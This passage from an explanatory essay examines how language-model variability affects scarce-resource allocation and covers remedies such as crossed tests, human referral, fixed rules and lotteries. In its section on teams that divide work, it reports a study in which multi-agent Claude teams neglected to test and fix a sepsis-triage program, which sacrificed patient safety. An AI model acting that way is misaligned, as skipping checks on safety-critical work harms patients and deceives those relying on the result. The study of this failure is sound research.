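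The experiment measured only stability, and its policy questions had no correct answers. The task was not an allocation decision, though a choice between health policies can affect who gets care. The experiment also ran for twenty rounds, while the ophthalmology councils had a single exchange, so the drift may be smaller in a short procedure. The exactly repeatable tests all used one small model, and other models may react less to rewording.

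### Discussion compared with plain averaging

If an office wants a committee to represent different interests, its members should not agree on everything. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) studied such a committee in a simulated clinic. Three agents, all running the small model Qwen3.5-4B, represented patient access, the doctor's workload and efficient use of the clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime on a scale from one to nine.

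The researchers used four conditions: an ordinary clinic, one with long waits, one with high overtime, and no clinic description. Before any discussion, each of the three agents kept to its role in all four conditions, giving its own concern more relative weight than the other two agents did.

They then revised their ratings over three rounds, with their role instructions unchanged. When they saw only each other's ratings, the expected difference remained clear in three of the 12 combinations and reversed in six. When they also exchanged arguments, it remained clear in one and reversed in three. In the other cases, the results were too uncertain to tell.

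For comparison, a simple formula moved every rating 35% of the way towards the group average in each round. All 12 differences survived, as they had to, because the formula shrinks the gaps between ratings without changing their order. The roles were lost in the discussions, but the comparison shows that ratings can move closer together without that loss, though not that averaging is wise.

Discussion also made the agents respond less to the facts. Before discussion, the average rating for waiting time was 0.59 points higher in the clinic with long waits than in the ordinary clinic. The difference fell to 0.29 points after the agents exchanged numbers, and to 0.19 after they exchanged arguments. Plain averaging keeps the full 0.59, because it leaves the group's average unchanged.

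The agents' arguments may explain this. In the second and third rounds, 96% of valid replies cited another agent's argument. In the clinic with long waits, only 9% of valid replies listed the average waiting time among the facts used. The agents mostly responded to one another, but their priorities did not always converge. In the high-overtime clinic, the spread of their priorities roughly doubled.

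Some of the change may have been unrelated to the discussion. Boresta and colleagues did not ask any agents to rate the criteria again on their own, and they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.2 between the first ratings and the discussion. The study tested whether priorities remained stable under different procedures, not whether they were accurate, since there were no correct ratings. The task was also not quite an allocation, because every patient received an appointment and the ratings determined how the schedule balanced patients' waiting against the clinic's time.

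An office that wants several interests represented could collect independent ratings and average them using weights it chooses. People could then challenge those weights, whereas a discussion can change the balance between interests without anyone deciding to change it.

### Teams that divide the work

Some groups of models split a task into parts instead of judging the same case together. This creates a different risk, which is that no member checks the overall result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined this risk in *Aligning AI Teams* by asking Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

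The instructions said the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. The agents had to decide which goal to prioritize.

Teams sacrificed more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have wider gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

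Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others in a group. Team members tested the complete program less often than single agents, so they found fewer harmful results. When they did find one, they were less likely to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to four points once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. This doesn't fully prove the cause, because the result is a statistical association and another Claude model identified the behaviour from transcripts.

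Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. This brought teams back to about the level of single agents on the sepsis task. Giving one programmer this responsibility without the document worked well with only three of the five models.

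Among these trials, deciding whom to treat under a cost target is the task most like allocation, although the budget was a goal rather than a fixed number of places. The main measure was how many sepsis cases the program caught, which is only one part of accuracy. A lower figure partly reflects a different balance between safety and cost, because programs that treated fewer patients also saved money. The researchers checked that the best remedies also improved the worst runs, but did not check whether the same patient received the same decision each time.

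A housing office could create a similar gap by having one agent check income, another medical need and a third how long each applicant has waited. Each agent could do its part correctly without any of them detecting that the final list left out every applicant with a missing medical form. Voting would not correct this, because each agent answers a different question.

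## What can be done besides adding more models?

An office that gets inconsistent answers from a language model can measure where the variation comes from, pass doubtful cases to a person, train the model differently, or use a fixed rule to make the final decision. These remedies reduce different errors, and some need past cases that people have already judged.

### Finding the largest source of variation

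In a crossed test, an office scores a sample of past applications with every combination of prompt wording and model, more than once each. With 100 applications, four wordings, three models and two runs, this takes 2,400 calls. Because every combination occurs, the office can separate the sources of variation. Differences between runs of the same combination on the same application are rerun variation. The office can also tell whether a wording only lowers everyone's score or changes the ranking by moving some applicants up and others down.

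Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, turns these comparisons into variances and predicts how well other designs would work. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the method on simulated ratings of 120 students' requests for more time. Reliability here is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects differences between the cases:

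reliability = *C* / (*C* + *P*/*p* + *M*/*m* + *X*/(*pm*) + *R*/(*pmr*)).

The office averages over *p* wordings, *m* models and *r* runs of each combination. *C* is the variance between cases. *P* measures how much changing the wording reorders the cases, and *M* how much changing the model does. *X* measures reordering specific to one pairing of wording and model, and *R* is the variance between reruns. In the simulation, *C* was 1.089, *P* 0.052, *M* 0.154, *X* 0.072 and *R* 0.108.

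| Wordings | Models | Runs of each | Calls per case | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

*M* is the largest source of error, so using three models reduces error more than five reruns do, and costs less. An office that had only rerun one prompt on one model would have missed this source of error, because the five runs agreed almost perfectly.

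The formula leaves out differences in how harshly the models score overall. When decisions use a fixed cut-off score, those differences also count as error, and the reliability of a single call falls to 0.67. Three models are too few to show how much models in general differ in harshness. The 95% confidence interval for that variance ran from 0.02 to 4.14.

Kishore built a bias towards long texts into the simulated models. Relative to the simulated human raters, they added 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. The crossed test counted the resulting score differences as real differences between cases, so the bias made the scores look more reliable. Only a comparison with the human scores revealed the bias.

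A looser approach, sometimes called opinion fuzzing, is to ask several models a question in many wordings and under several roles, such as an expert or a sceptic, and study both the average and the spread of the answers. This may suit an open question such as a forecast. Adding roles is questionable for an allocation, because a model playing a sceptic may apply different criteria, and a crossed test needs all the wordings to mean the same thing.

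### Crossed tests on real cases

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) ran a crossed test on US consumers' complaints about financial firms. Two models rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, imitating writers who differed in age, education, social status and location, with instructions to keep every fact. A decision model called Jev then estimated the probability that each version deserved money, with the answer options in all six orders.

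47% of the variation between versions of the same complaint depended on which model rewrote it, and another 39% came mostly from the individual paraphrase. Option order and rerun noise contributed 12%, and the background of the writer being imitated contributed only 1.6%.

As these shares suggest, averaging over option orders achieved little. Two versions of a complaint led to different decisions about money 3.3% of the time with one order and 3.2% with all six averaged. Averaging over wordings was not much better. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the complaints in three standard styles and took the majority of the three resulting decisions. Disagreement fell from 4.1% to 3.6% when GPT-4o-mini decided and from 2.3% to 1.9% when Jev did, though the reduction for GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance.

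Converting every complaint into one standard style did not detectably make decisions more consistent, perhaps because the standardised text is itself another paraphrase. It cut GPT-4o-mini's small preference for college-educated writing by 94%, but reversed two of Jev's preferences. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged some for changing a fact. Among the versions that passed, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still disagreed 94% as often as among all versions.

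The choice of model mattered most in Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, where three models judged whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score, while wording made up less than 0.5%. These shares are a poor guide for an allocation office because they describe an average over all the replies, in which random changes to individual replies largely cancel out. Rerun noise was large for single replies, and an applicant's place depends on a single score.

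The largest source of variance also differs between tasks. Reruns accounted for 10.6 to 33.7% of the variance in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026). In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from several providers scored the same texts, and differences between the texts accounted for 34.4% of the variation on average. An office therefore has to test its own applications, but the test can be small. In one of Messing's examples, a pilot led to the same general recommendations as a study eight times its size.

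### Sending cases to a person

Referral means that a person decides the cases on which the model seems unreliable. In the simplest version, the office asks the model about each application in several wordings, or asks several models, and refers the case unless all the answers match.

The number of referrals depends on how many versions the office tries. In Priest's experiment, GPT-5-mini made different decisions about money for two versions of the same complaint 6.3% of the time, but for 22.9% of complaints, the 36 versions did not all get the same decision. Referral could also burden some groups more than others. Priest found no sign of this when Jev referred the 20% of cases it was least certain about, though the test could have missed a small difference.

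In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested referral on 540 job-interview answers, all written by GPT-5.4-mini. Some answers showed the required skill, some showed bad practice, and some left out the information needed to judge. Each came in three styles. A model classified the evidence on each of three criteria as positive, negative or insufficient and quoted the answer in support. A fixed rule then advanced candidates with three positives, rejected those with any negative and deferred the rest.

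Alsayed added two checks. First, a program confirmed that each quotation appeared in the answer. Then a stability check compared the decisions on three versions of an answer that an AI annotator had judged equivalent. It deferred all three versions unless they had all led to the same decision, advance or reject. The table shows the results of the final test on 216 answers.

| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that differed from the reference |
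|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | 71.3% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) |
| Evidence categories | 92.6% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Categories and quotation check | 90.3% | 8 of 195 (4.1%) |
| Categories and both checks | 85.2% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) |

The stability check withheld 11 more decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference. In each of those ten cases, two versions of an answer had passed and the third had been deferred, so the check withheld both passes. The check did better in an earlier round, where 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld had differed from the reference. Withholding 26 at random would have caught only three or four that differed.

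The reference decisions came mostly from AI, and no real candidates took part, so the study measures the drawbacks of the checks better than their benefits. The "insufficient" category is still useful for allocation, because an office can ask for a missing document instead of rejecting the applicant. But the model did not always detect missing information. All six candidates wrongly advanced under the evidence categories had answers designed to be incomplete.

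### A guarantee for the cases the model keeps

An office that has cases people have already judged can use them to set the referral threshold more carefully. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had models choose the better of two texts. Each model typically answered five times, each time with different examples of human preferences in the prompt. Its confidence was the average probability it gave to its choice.

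The researchers compared these choices with human ones, typically on 500 cases. They started with a very high confidence threshold and lowered it step by step, stopping before the highest plausible rate of disagreement with people (the upper end of a confidence interval) exceeded a chosen limit. If the limit is 10%, the method guarantees with at least 90% probability that the model will match the human majority on at least 90% of the cases it answers. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger model and stay undecided if that model is also unsure.

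With a 90% target, the method answered 55.7% of questions about summaries and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. With an 85% target, it answered 63.2% of questions about chatbot replies and met the target in 91.0% of trials. Taking GPT-4's stated probabilities at face value met the 85% target in only 0.1% of trials. The guarantee held in both tests, but the method would have left between a third and a half of the cases to people.

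The guarantee covers agreement with a human majority, which may be wrong, and it applies only on average. A model could agree with people on 90% of all applications and still disagree with them on most of those written in clumsy English. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The method still worked on replies from chatbots that were absent from those cases, but a change in housing law could alter applications much more than a new chatbot alters replies.

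Referral also moves some of the inconsistency to people. Human judges agreed with one another less on the cases the method left undecided (81.5%) than on those it answered (90.2%). A referred applicant's result may therefore depend on which official reviews the case.

### What referral misses

Disagreement can't reveal an error that every model makes, such as the 29 unanimous errors in the nine-model test on sentence pairs.

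*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) accepted a proof only if three models all passed it. Of 1,000 proofs, 45 passed although a human grader had failed them. A stronger model then regraded 25 of these without seeing the earlier grades and failed 15. Some of the 45 may therefore have been sound, but requiring unanimity probably let a fair number of bad proofs through.

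High confidence doesn't solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 84 errors that one decision model made confidently. Three language models made the same errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

Cases that people have already judged can be used to measure how often confident answers are wrong, though not to predict which new answers will be wrong. An office without such cases can have staff review a random sample of unanimous decisions. If 5% of those decisions are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one error.

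### Training a model to be consistent

An office could train a model to give fewer inconsistent answers instead of catching them. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried this with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They used pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differed only in whether the person was male or female.

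The model wrote several answers to both versions, and a program gave each a reward. Training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was a weighted sum,

reward = *αH* + *βF*, with *α* + *β* = 1,

where *H* is the entropy of the answer's text, meant to measure how informative it is, and *F* is higher when the two versions' answers have similar entropy. Entropy here measures how evenly the text uses different symbols.

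After training, the gap in average entropy between the male and female versions fell from 0.06 to zero for job questions and from 0.21 to 0.03 for investment questions. Neither original gap was statistically significant, so there may have been little inconsistency of this kind to remove.

A more serious problem is that answers with equal entropy can give opposite advice. "Choose Ana, not Ben" and "Choose Ben, not Ana" contain the same letters, so their entropy is identical. To be useful for allocation, the reward would have to compare the decisions themselves.

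Rewarding a model for consistency would not make its decisions right. Suppose a model gives a flat to the needier family under six of ten wordings of the prompt. Training could make it do so under all ten or under none, and either result would earn the full reward. If the model learned to give the wrong answer every time, rewording the prompt would no longer expose the error, and the case would never be referred for disagreement.

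### Training on human choices

Training a model on human decisions gives it an external standard. Dickerson and colleagues used the choices of 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of kidney patients. They trained four open models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, and then had the models predict the last ten. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which takes much less computation than retraining a whole model.

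Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58.0% to 76.7%. When people could also choose to flip a coin, its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 65.8%. The trained models still often failed to match people's coin flips. More than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where people had made a choice, and the models missed over 75% of the cases where people had flipped a coin.

These figures measure how well the models predict people's choices, not whether the models decide more consistently. When people disagree about a pair, a model that gives only one answer for it cannot match them all. The training also teaches the models whatever the participants valued. For example, it made the models favour lighter drinkers more often, which a transplant service might consider unfair.

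A decision tree, which applies a short series of yes/no tests to the patients' attributes, predicted 77.6% of the choices made without the coin option, slightly more than Qwen. Once built, a tree always gives the same answer for the same facts. When a case consists of a few clear attributes, using a language model may add variation without any benefit.

### Letting a fixed rule decide

Few applications arrive as a set of clear attributes, but a language model can extract facts such as whether a family has an eviction notice, how many children it has and how long it has waited. A program then adds up the points that the policy assigns to each fact. The model no longer weighs one need against another, and an applicant can check the sum and dispute a single fact.

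The remaining variation comes from how the model extracts facts from the files. If a rule uses ten facts and the model misreads each one in 2% of files, 18% of files will contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes won't move anyone across the cut-off. Staff can also check a fact against a document more easily than an overall judgment of need.

There is little direct evidence that this arrangement lowers the flip rate. In an early round of Alsayed's study, all three versions of an answer got the same recommendation in 25 of 27 groups when the model classified evidence, and in 23 when it gave numerical scores. That difference is too small to be good evidence. Du's experiment with conflicting preferences offers indirect support, because the models' choices became consistent once the prompt stated the principle.

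Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, compared language models with simpler programs. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and changed only the presentation of their résumés, such as the layout or the polish of the prose. Six small language models scored each résumé separately. In 28.5 to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates, the result changed with the presentation. (A change from a tie to a narrow win also counted.)

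Two programs that matched words in the résumé to the job's requirements changed only 4.0% and 5.2% of their results. But they ranked the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half of the pairs, compared with 78% for the best language model. The test also favoured them, because most of the relevant phrases survived the changes. A fixed rule that counted required skills, tasks and years of experience never changed its result and ranked every pair correctly, but this was guaranteed because the researchers had built the candidates from those same facts. None of the systems used a language model to extract the facts and then applied a fixed rule to them.

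### The record of points rules in homelessness services

The VI-SPDAT, the vulnerability score used in St. Louis, is a fixed rule, so the same answers always produce the same total. A person's score can still change, because people do not always give the same answers. According to Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018), 89% of people whom services in one US county assessed twice with the original version got a different score the second time. In some places, one point can decide which kind of housing a person is offered.

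Some of those changes may have been justified by changes in people's circumstances. A Utah study summarised in NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools* (2025) found that scores matched less well when a different provider did the second assessment or when more time had passed. Shame or fear may also affect the answers. For example, one question reproduced by Pokharel and colleagues is whether people sell their prescribed painkillers.

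The points themselves can also be badly chosen, which a language model would not fix even if it filled in the form perfectly. In the Homeless Hub research, having a health condition was associated with lower measured vulnerability, and higher scores barely predicted who would return to homelessness. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that white clients in Los Angeles tended to score higher than others. The city's homelessness authority now uses the score to determine eligibility instead of rank. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania replaced the tool. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) cites the tool's weak predictions and a 45-minute interview that former clients feared could retraumatise people.

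### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What it reduces | Main cost | Reference data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed test | Nothing directly, but it shows what to average over | Often thousands of calls, repeated when the model changes | None |
| Referral on disagreement | Errors that make answers differ | Several calls per case, plus staff time | None |
| Referral with a calibrated threshold | Disagreement with people on the cases the model decides | The same, plus collecting human judgments | Several hundred judged cases |
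| Consistency training | Prompt variation, if the reward compares decisions | Training, with access to the model's parameters | Sets of equivalent prompts |
| Training on human choices | Departures from those people's choices | Training, plus collecting the choices | Thousands of choices |
| Fixed rule with extracted facts | Variation in how the model weighs the facts | Writing and testing the rule | Checked facts, and later outcomes to test the points |

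Fixed rules combine well with the other remedies. An office can run a crossed test on each extracted fact. It might find that models agree on the number of children but not on whether a letter counts as an eviction notice. It then needs to refer only the applications where the disputed fact would move someone across the cut-off.

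## Who is affected when decisions become uniform?

Making decisions more uniform can hurt some applicants. In the earlier example, applicants with misleading files fared worse under a majority vote than under a single model. An applicant whom most models undervalue has a chance only if decisions vary. But places are limited, so each time such an applicant is selected by chance, someone else misses out. The effect on an applicant also depends on whether they can apply again at an institution that decides differently.

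### Refused everywhere

In an algorithmic monoculture, many institutions make decisions with the same or very similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field has the same crop. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) reports that over a third of the Fortune 100, a list of large US companies, used the same automated system to screen job candidates.

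Creel and Hellman argue that a single employer with an arbitrary rule, such as interviewing only people with purple shoelaces, does not usually wrong the people it rejects, because they can apply elsewhere. But if many employers use a system with the same arbitrary rule, those people lose access to much of the job market. Harm on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none because it does not help the employers. Buying systems from different companies may not solve the problem if those companies all train their systems on the same data.

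Monoculture can also harm the institutions making the decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking available to both. Under certain conditions, each firm does best by using the shared ranking, whatever the other does, yet they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

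When two firms use the same ranking, the second firm has to take the runner-up. A separate ranking might put somebody else first. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list is better, on average, than the runner-up.

The loss is probably modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare".

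### Twenty firms and the same résumés

Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes. They also simulated hiring by firms, using 60 real résumés and 20 models. Every firm had the same job description and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. The researchers counted the applicants no firm interviewed.

If 20 firms each independently interviewed a random 25% of applicants, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly as many as if five or six firms had chosen independently at random. If all 20 firms used one model and ranked applicants identically, 75% would get no interview. Giving firms different models from one company, or the latest model from each company, left out somewhat more applicants than choosing models at random, but far fewer than using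 a single model.

The 20% is not an error rate, because the résumés came from several fields, including web development and finance, and many applicants did not suit the job. Twenty perfect evaluators would all interview the same quarter of applicants and leave out the other 75%. The simulation also counts interviews, which one person can get from many firms, whereas most people can accept only one job.

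### When the number of places is fixed

If each person can take only one place and every place is filled, uniform decisions do not change how many people miss out. For example, a hundred flats house a hundred households, however officials choose among applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) starts from this point and argues that monoculture can make applicants better off on average.

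In their model, a firm's estimate of an applicant is the applicant's true value *v* plus a random error. With a shared algorithm, all firms have the same estimate, and the applicant gets a job if

*v* + *X* > *P*,

where *X* is the error and *P* the cut-off. If *m* firms make separate estimates, the applicant needs only one of them to be high enough:

*v* + max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₘ) > *P*′.

The cut-off *P*′ is higher than *P* because everyone has several chances to get a high estimate.

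When firms share an algorithm, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite job, whereas with separate estimates an applicant's only offer might come from a firm they rank low. But one bad shared estimate can also leave a strong applicant with no offers, when at least one of many firms estimating separately would almost certainly have recognised them. When there are many firms and extreme errors are rare, separate estimates give nearly all the jobs to the strongest applicants.

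Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in simulated markets where 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, than in any other market. But firms did worse in this market than in any other that used language models. They did best with the latest models, which made similar errors but were more accurate.

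A shared model also reduced the advantage of people who could apply more often. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

These averages don't show who misses out. Peng and Garg say their results do not address the concern that monoculture could spread racial or other biases. If every housing office used a model that undervalued clumsy English, the same number of households would get flats, but people who wrote clumsily would be refused more often.

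Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that separate algorithms can also leave out an entire group, even if none of them ranks the group last. They add that discrimination may be easier to find in one shared algorithm than in the combined effects of many. They acknowledge that their argument about fixed places has limits. For example, every film festival can give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more people without an award.

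### If every institution shares an ensemble

Combining models does not end monoculture if every institution uses the same ensemble, because anyone it undervalues is undervalued everywhere. It can still improve the choices. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. Hiring was best when the firms shared an average of many estimates, almost as good when each firm used a separate estimate, and worst when they all shared a single estimate. The estimates had independent errors, so an ensemble of language models would probably gain less.

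Institutions may also never discover such a mistake, because they see only how the people they select perform. In another simulation by Hedden and Raghavan, firms hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds and always took whoever looked best. Firms that began with separate information made better choices overall than firms that began with the same limited information, and their records were a more accurate guide to the best candidates. Firms that pooled all the separate information at the start chose best of all, and their records were about as informative as those of firms that began with separate information.

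### Many selections can be equally good

A different selection of people can be just as good. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses its title phrase for cases where many different selections would achieve the same overall result. If 25 qualified people apply for ten places, there are about 3.3 million ways to fill all ten with qualified people.

To test whether equally accurate models would produce this range of selections, the researchers simulated a care programme with too few places, using a partly artificial dataset modelled on real hospital records. In one version, 250 of 1,000 patients got a place, while about 320 qualified by having at least two chronic illnesses in the following year. The researchers built hundreds of models of similar accuracy by changing the information used, the training data, the order of the data or the models' internal numbers. The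 models were scoring formulas and neural networks, not language models.

Each selection contained about 218 qualified patients. Drawing at random from all selections with that many qualified patients would have given each qualified patient a 68% chance of a place. But between 15 and 30% of qualified patients were not selected by any model, depending on how the researchers built the models. Any two models gave a patient the same result 95 to 99% of the time, compared with 80% for two randomly drawn selections of equal quality.

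The researchers also averaged the models' predictions and selected the 250 patients with the highest averages. The patients in this ensemble's list tended to be older than those in a typical selection of equal quality. A hospital that treated the list as the only reasonable one would overlook many younger patients who also qualified.

The ensemble may still have been fair. The measure treats a patient with two illnesses and one with six as equally good choices, while a hospital might prefer the sicker patient, who may also be older. A hospital also can't draw from all the equally good selections, because it doesn't know in advance who will qualify. But it can vary the selection near the cut-off. When the researchers ranked selections by predicted quality, the first and the 10,000th contained almost the same share of qualified patients on average.

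### The case for a lottery

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that offices should use lotteries for many such decisions. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. Broome also finds it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance at all. A weighted lottery gives both people a chance, with better odds for the person with the stronger claim.

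The second argument concerns uncertainty. Predicted claims contain errors, and always selecting the highest scores means that those errors harm the same people each time.

A weighted lottery can be unfair when some people have much stronger claims than others. Jain and colleagues discuss a patient with a 99% chance of surviving after a transplant and another with a 1% chance. It would seem deeply unfair to the first patient if the second won the organ. They therefore suggest a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to the people with the strongest claims and fills the rest by lottery from people near the cut-off.

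Suppose an office has three flats to allocate. Ana's claim scores 95, Ben's 60, Cara's 50, Dev's 40 and Eve's 10. Ana gets a flat outright, and Eve scores too far below the others to enter the draw for the other two. For each of those flats, a person's chance is their score divided by the total score of everyone still in the draw.

| Applicant | Score | Chance of the first flat drawn | Chance of either flat |
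|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 60 | 60/150 = 40% | 75% |
| Cara | 50 | 50/150 = 33% | 68% |
| Dev | 40 | 40/150 = 27% | 58% |

If Ben wins the first flat, for example, Cara's chance of the second is 50/90 and Dev's is 40/90. Ben's claim is 1.5 times as strong as Dev's, but his overall chance of getting a flat is only about 1.3 times Dev's, because anyone who loses the first draw enters the second.

If a lottery gives people chances in proportion to their scores, the scores must measure how strong each claim is, not just rank the claims. Adding 100 points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but make people's chances more equal. Many points systems only rank people, so an office using one would need to choose its lottery weights separately.

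Jain and colleagues tested partial lotteries on Swiss records from 2003, using models that predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year. A quarter of people could get help. When all the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, about 63% of those selected did stay unemployed that long. Giving half the places to the people at highest risk and drawing the other half by lot from people near the cut-off lowered this accuracy by only 0.8%.

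They also used disagreement between models to set the lottery odds. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. Anyone selected by all 11 got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had selected them. With one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by lottery and reduced accuracy from 64.3% to 64.1%. An office could use an ensemble's votes in the same way. An applicant with five votes out of 11 would have a chance of getting a place instead of losing to the majority. Someone with no votes would still have no chance, so the lottery does not correct an error that every model makes.

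### Why accidental variation is not a lottery

When rewording a prompt changes who gets a flat, the result may look random, but nobody has chosen or knows the odds. Those odds may depend on who is listed first or who writes fluently. An official could also distort them by trying different prompts until one gives the result they want.

Before a declared lottery, the office publishes the rules, the method of drawing and the weights, which are listed under code numbers to protect privacy. An auditor can then check whether the weights follow the policy and repeat the draw using the recorded random number.

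Raising a language model's temperature does not create a fair lottery, because the odds would depend on the temperature setting and not only on the strength of the claim. An office that wants a lottery should first assess the claims as consistently as possible and then use an ordinary random-number program for the draw.

Jain and colleagues similarly argue that although human decisions vary, prejudice can concentrate the bad outcomes on the same groups, so this variation is no substitute for a planned lottery.

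### Objections to lotteries

One objection to a lottery is that it treats similar people differently. If Ben and Cara have almost equal claims, only one of them may get a flat. Unequal outcomes are unavoidable when there are too few flats, but the lottery at least gives them similar chances. Hedden and Raghavan question whether fairness requires similar chances when claims differ even slightly. Perhaps the person with the stronger claim should get the flat. They point out that Broome offers no argument for weighted lotteries beyond finding them plausible.

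They also show that adding randomness can move an allocation further from the fair one. If two people should have a 90% and a 10% chance of getting a place, giving it to the first person for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

Predictability matters because people make plans around these decisions. Creel and Hellman suggest that applicants may be entitled to be judged by the criteria an employer announced if they relied on them when applying. An office should therefore announce a lottery before people apply, not introduce one afterwards to settle an awkward case. Even then, a family with a 68% chance of getting a flat can't safely give notice on its current home.

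Lotteries also complicate appeals. An explanation of a decision lets an applicant correct a false record, such as a bankruptcy that never happened. In a lottery, Dev could show that the office had scored his claim too low, but nobody could be sure that he would have won with the right score. The office needs a rule for such cases in advance, such as entering the applicant in the next draw with extra weight.

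The most serious drawback of a lottery is that someone with greater need can lose. Ben has the strongest claim in the draw but misses out 25% of the time. If the scores measure need correctly, drawing lots for the two flats meets about 8% less need on average than giving them to Ben and Cara. Even an imprecise score usually contains some information about need, so Jain and colleagues seem to go too far in suggesting that uncertainty may make such losses illusory. In the Swiss tests, the lotteries generally reduced accuracy slightly. The case for a lottery is strongest where the differences between scores are too small to trust.

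### One institution or many

Equal chances, clear reasons, appeals and the harm of passing over people in greater need all matter even when only one institution decides. They matter most when an applicant has no alternative, as when one body allocates all the kidneys or public housing in a region. Creel and Hellman tolerate an arbitrary rule at a single employer, but their view does little to excuse one at such a body, especially if applicants relied on its published criteria.

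A single institution can also refuse the same people year after year. This is less likely when it allocates housing by need, because households that get a flat leave the queue and others move up. Winning a research grant can strengthen the next application, so the same people may keep winning.

Whether an applicant is refused everywhere depends on many institutions. If one employer changes its model, that does little for an applicant whom all the others reject. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that each firm may also have good reason to keep using the shared system. Creel and Hellman would make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate hiring or lending. They also propose that institutions choose at random among equally good models for each decision.

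In an example with ten qualified candidates, one model finds everyone except Juan, and another finds everyone except Alice. If five firms all use the first model, Juan never makes a shortlist. If each firm picks one of the two models at random, Juan has about a 3% chance of missing all five shortlists. Alice now has the same risk, where before she had none. The firms must choose separately, because a single shared draw would exclude either Juan or Alice from every shortlist.

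Separate draws have a drawback when each person can hold only one place. Research on school admissions, which Peng and Garg discuss, finds that more pupils get their first choice when all schools use the same lottery number for a pupil than when each school draws a separate one.
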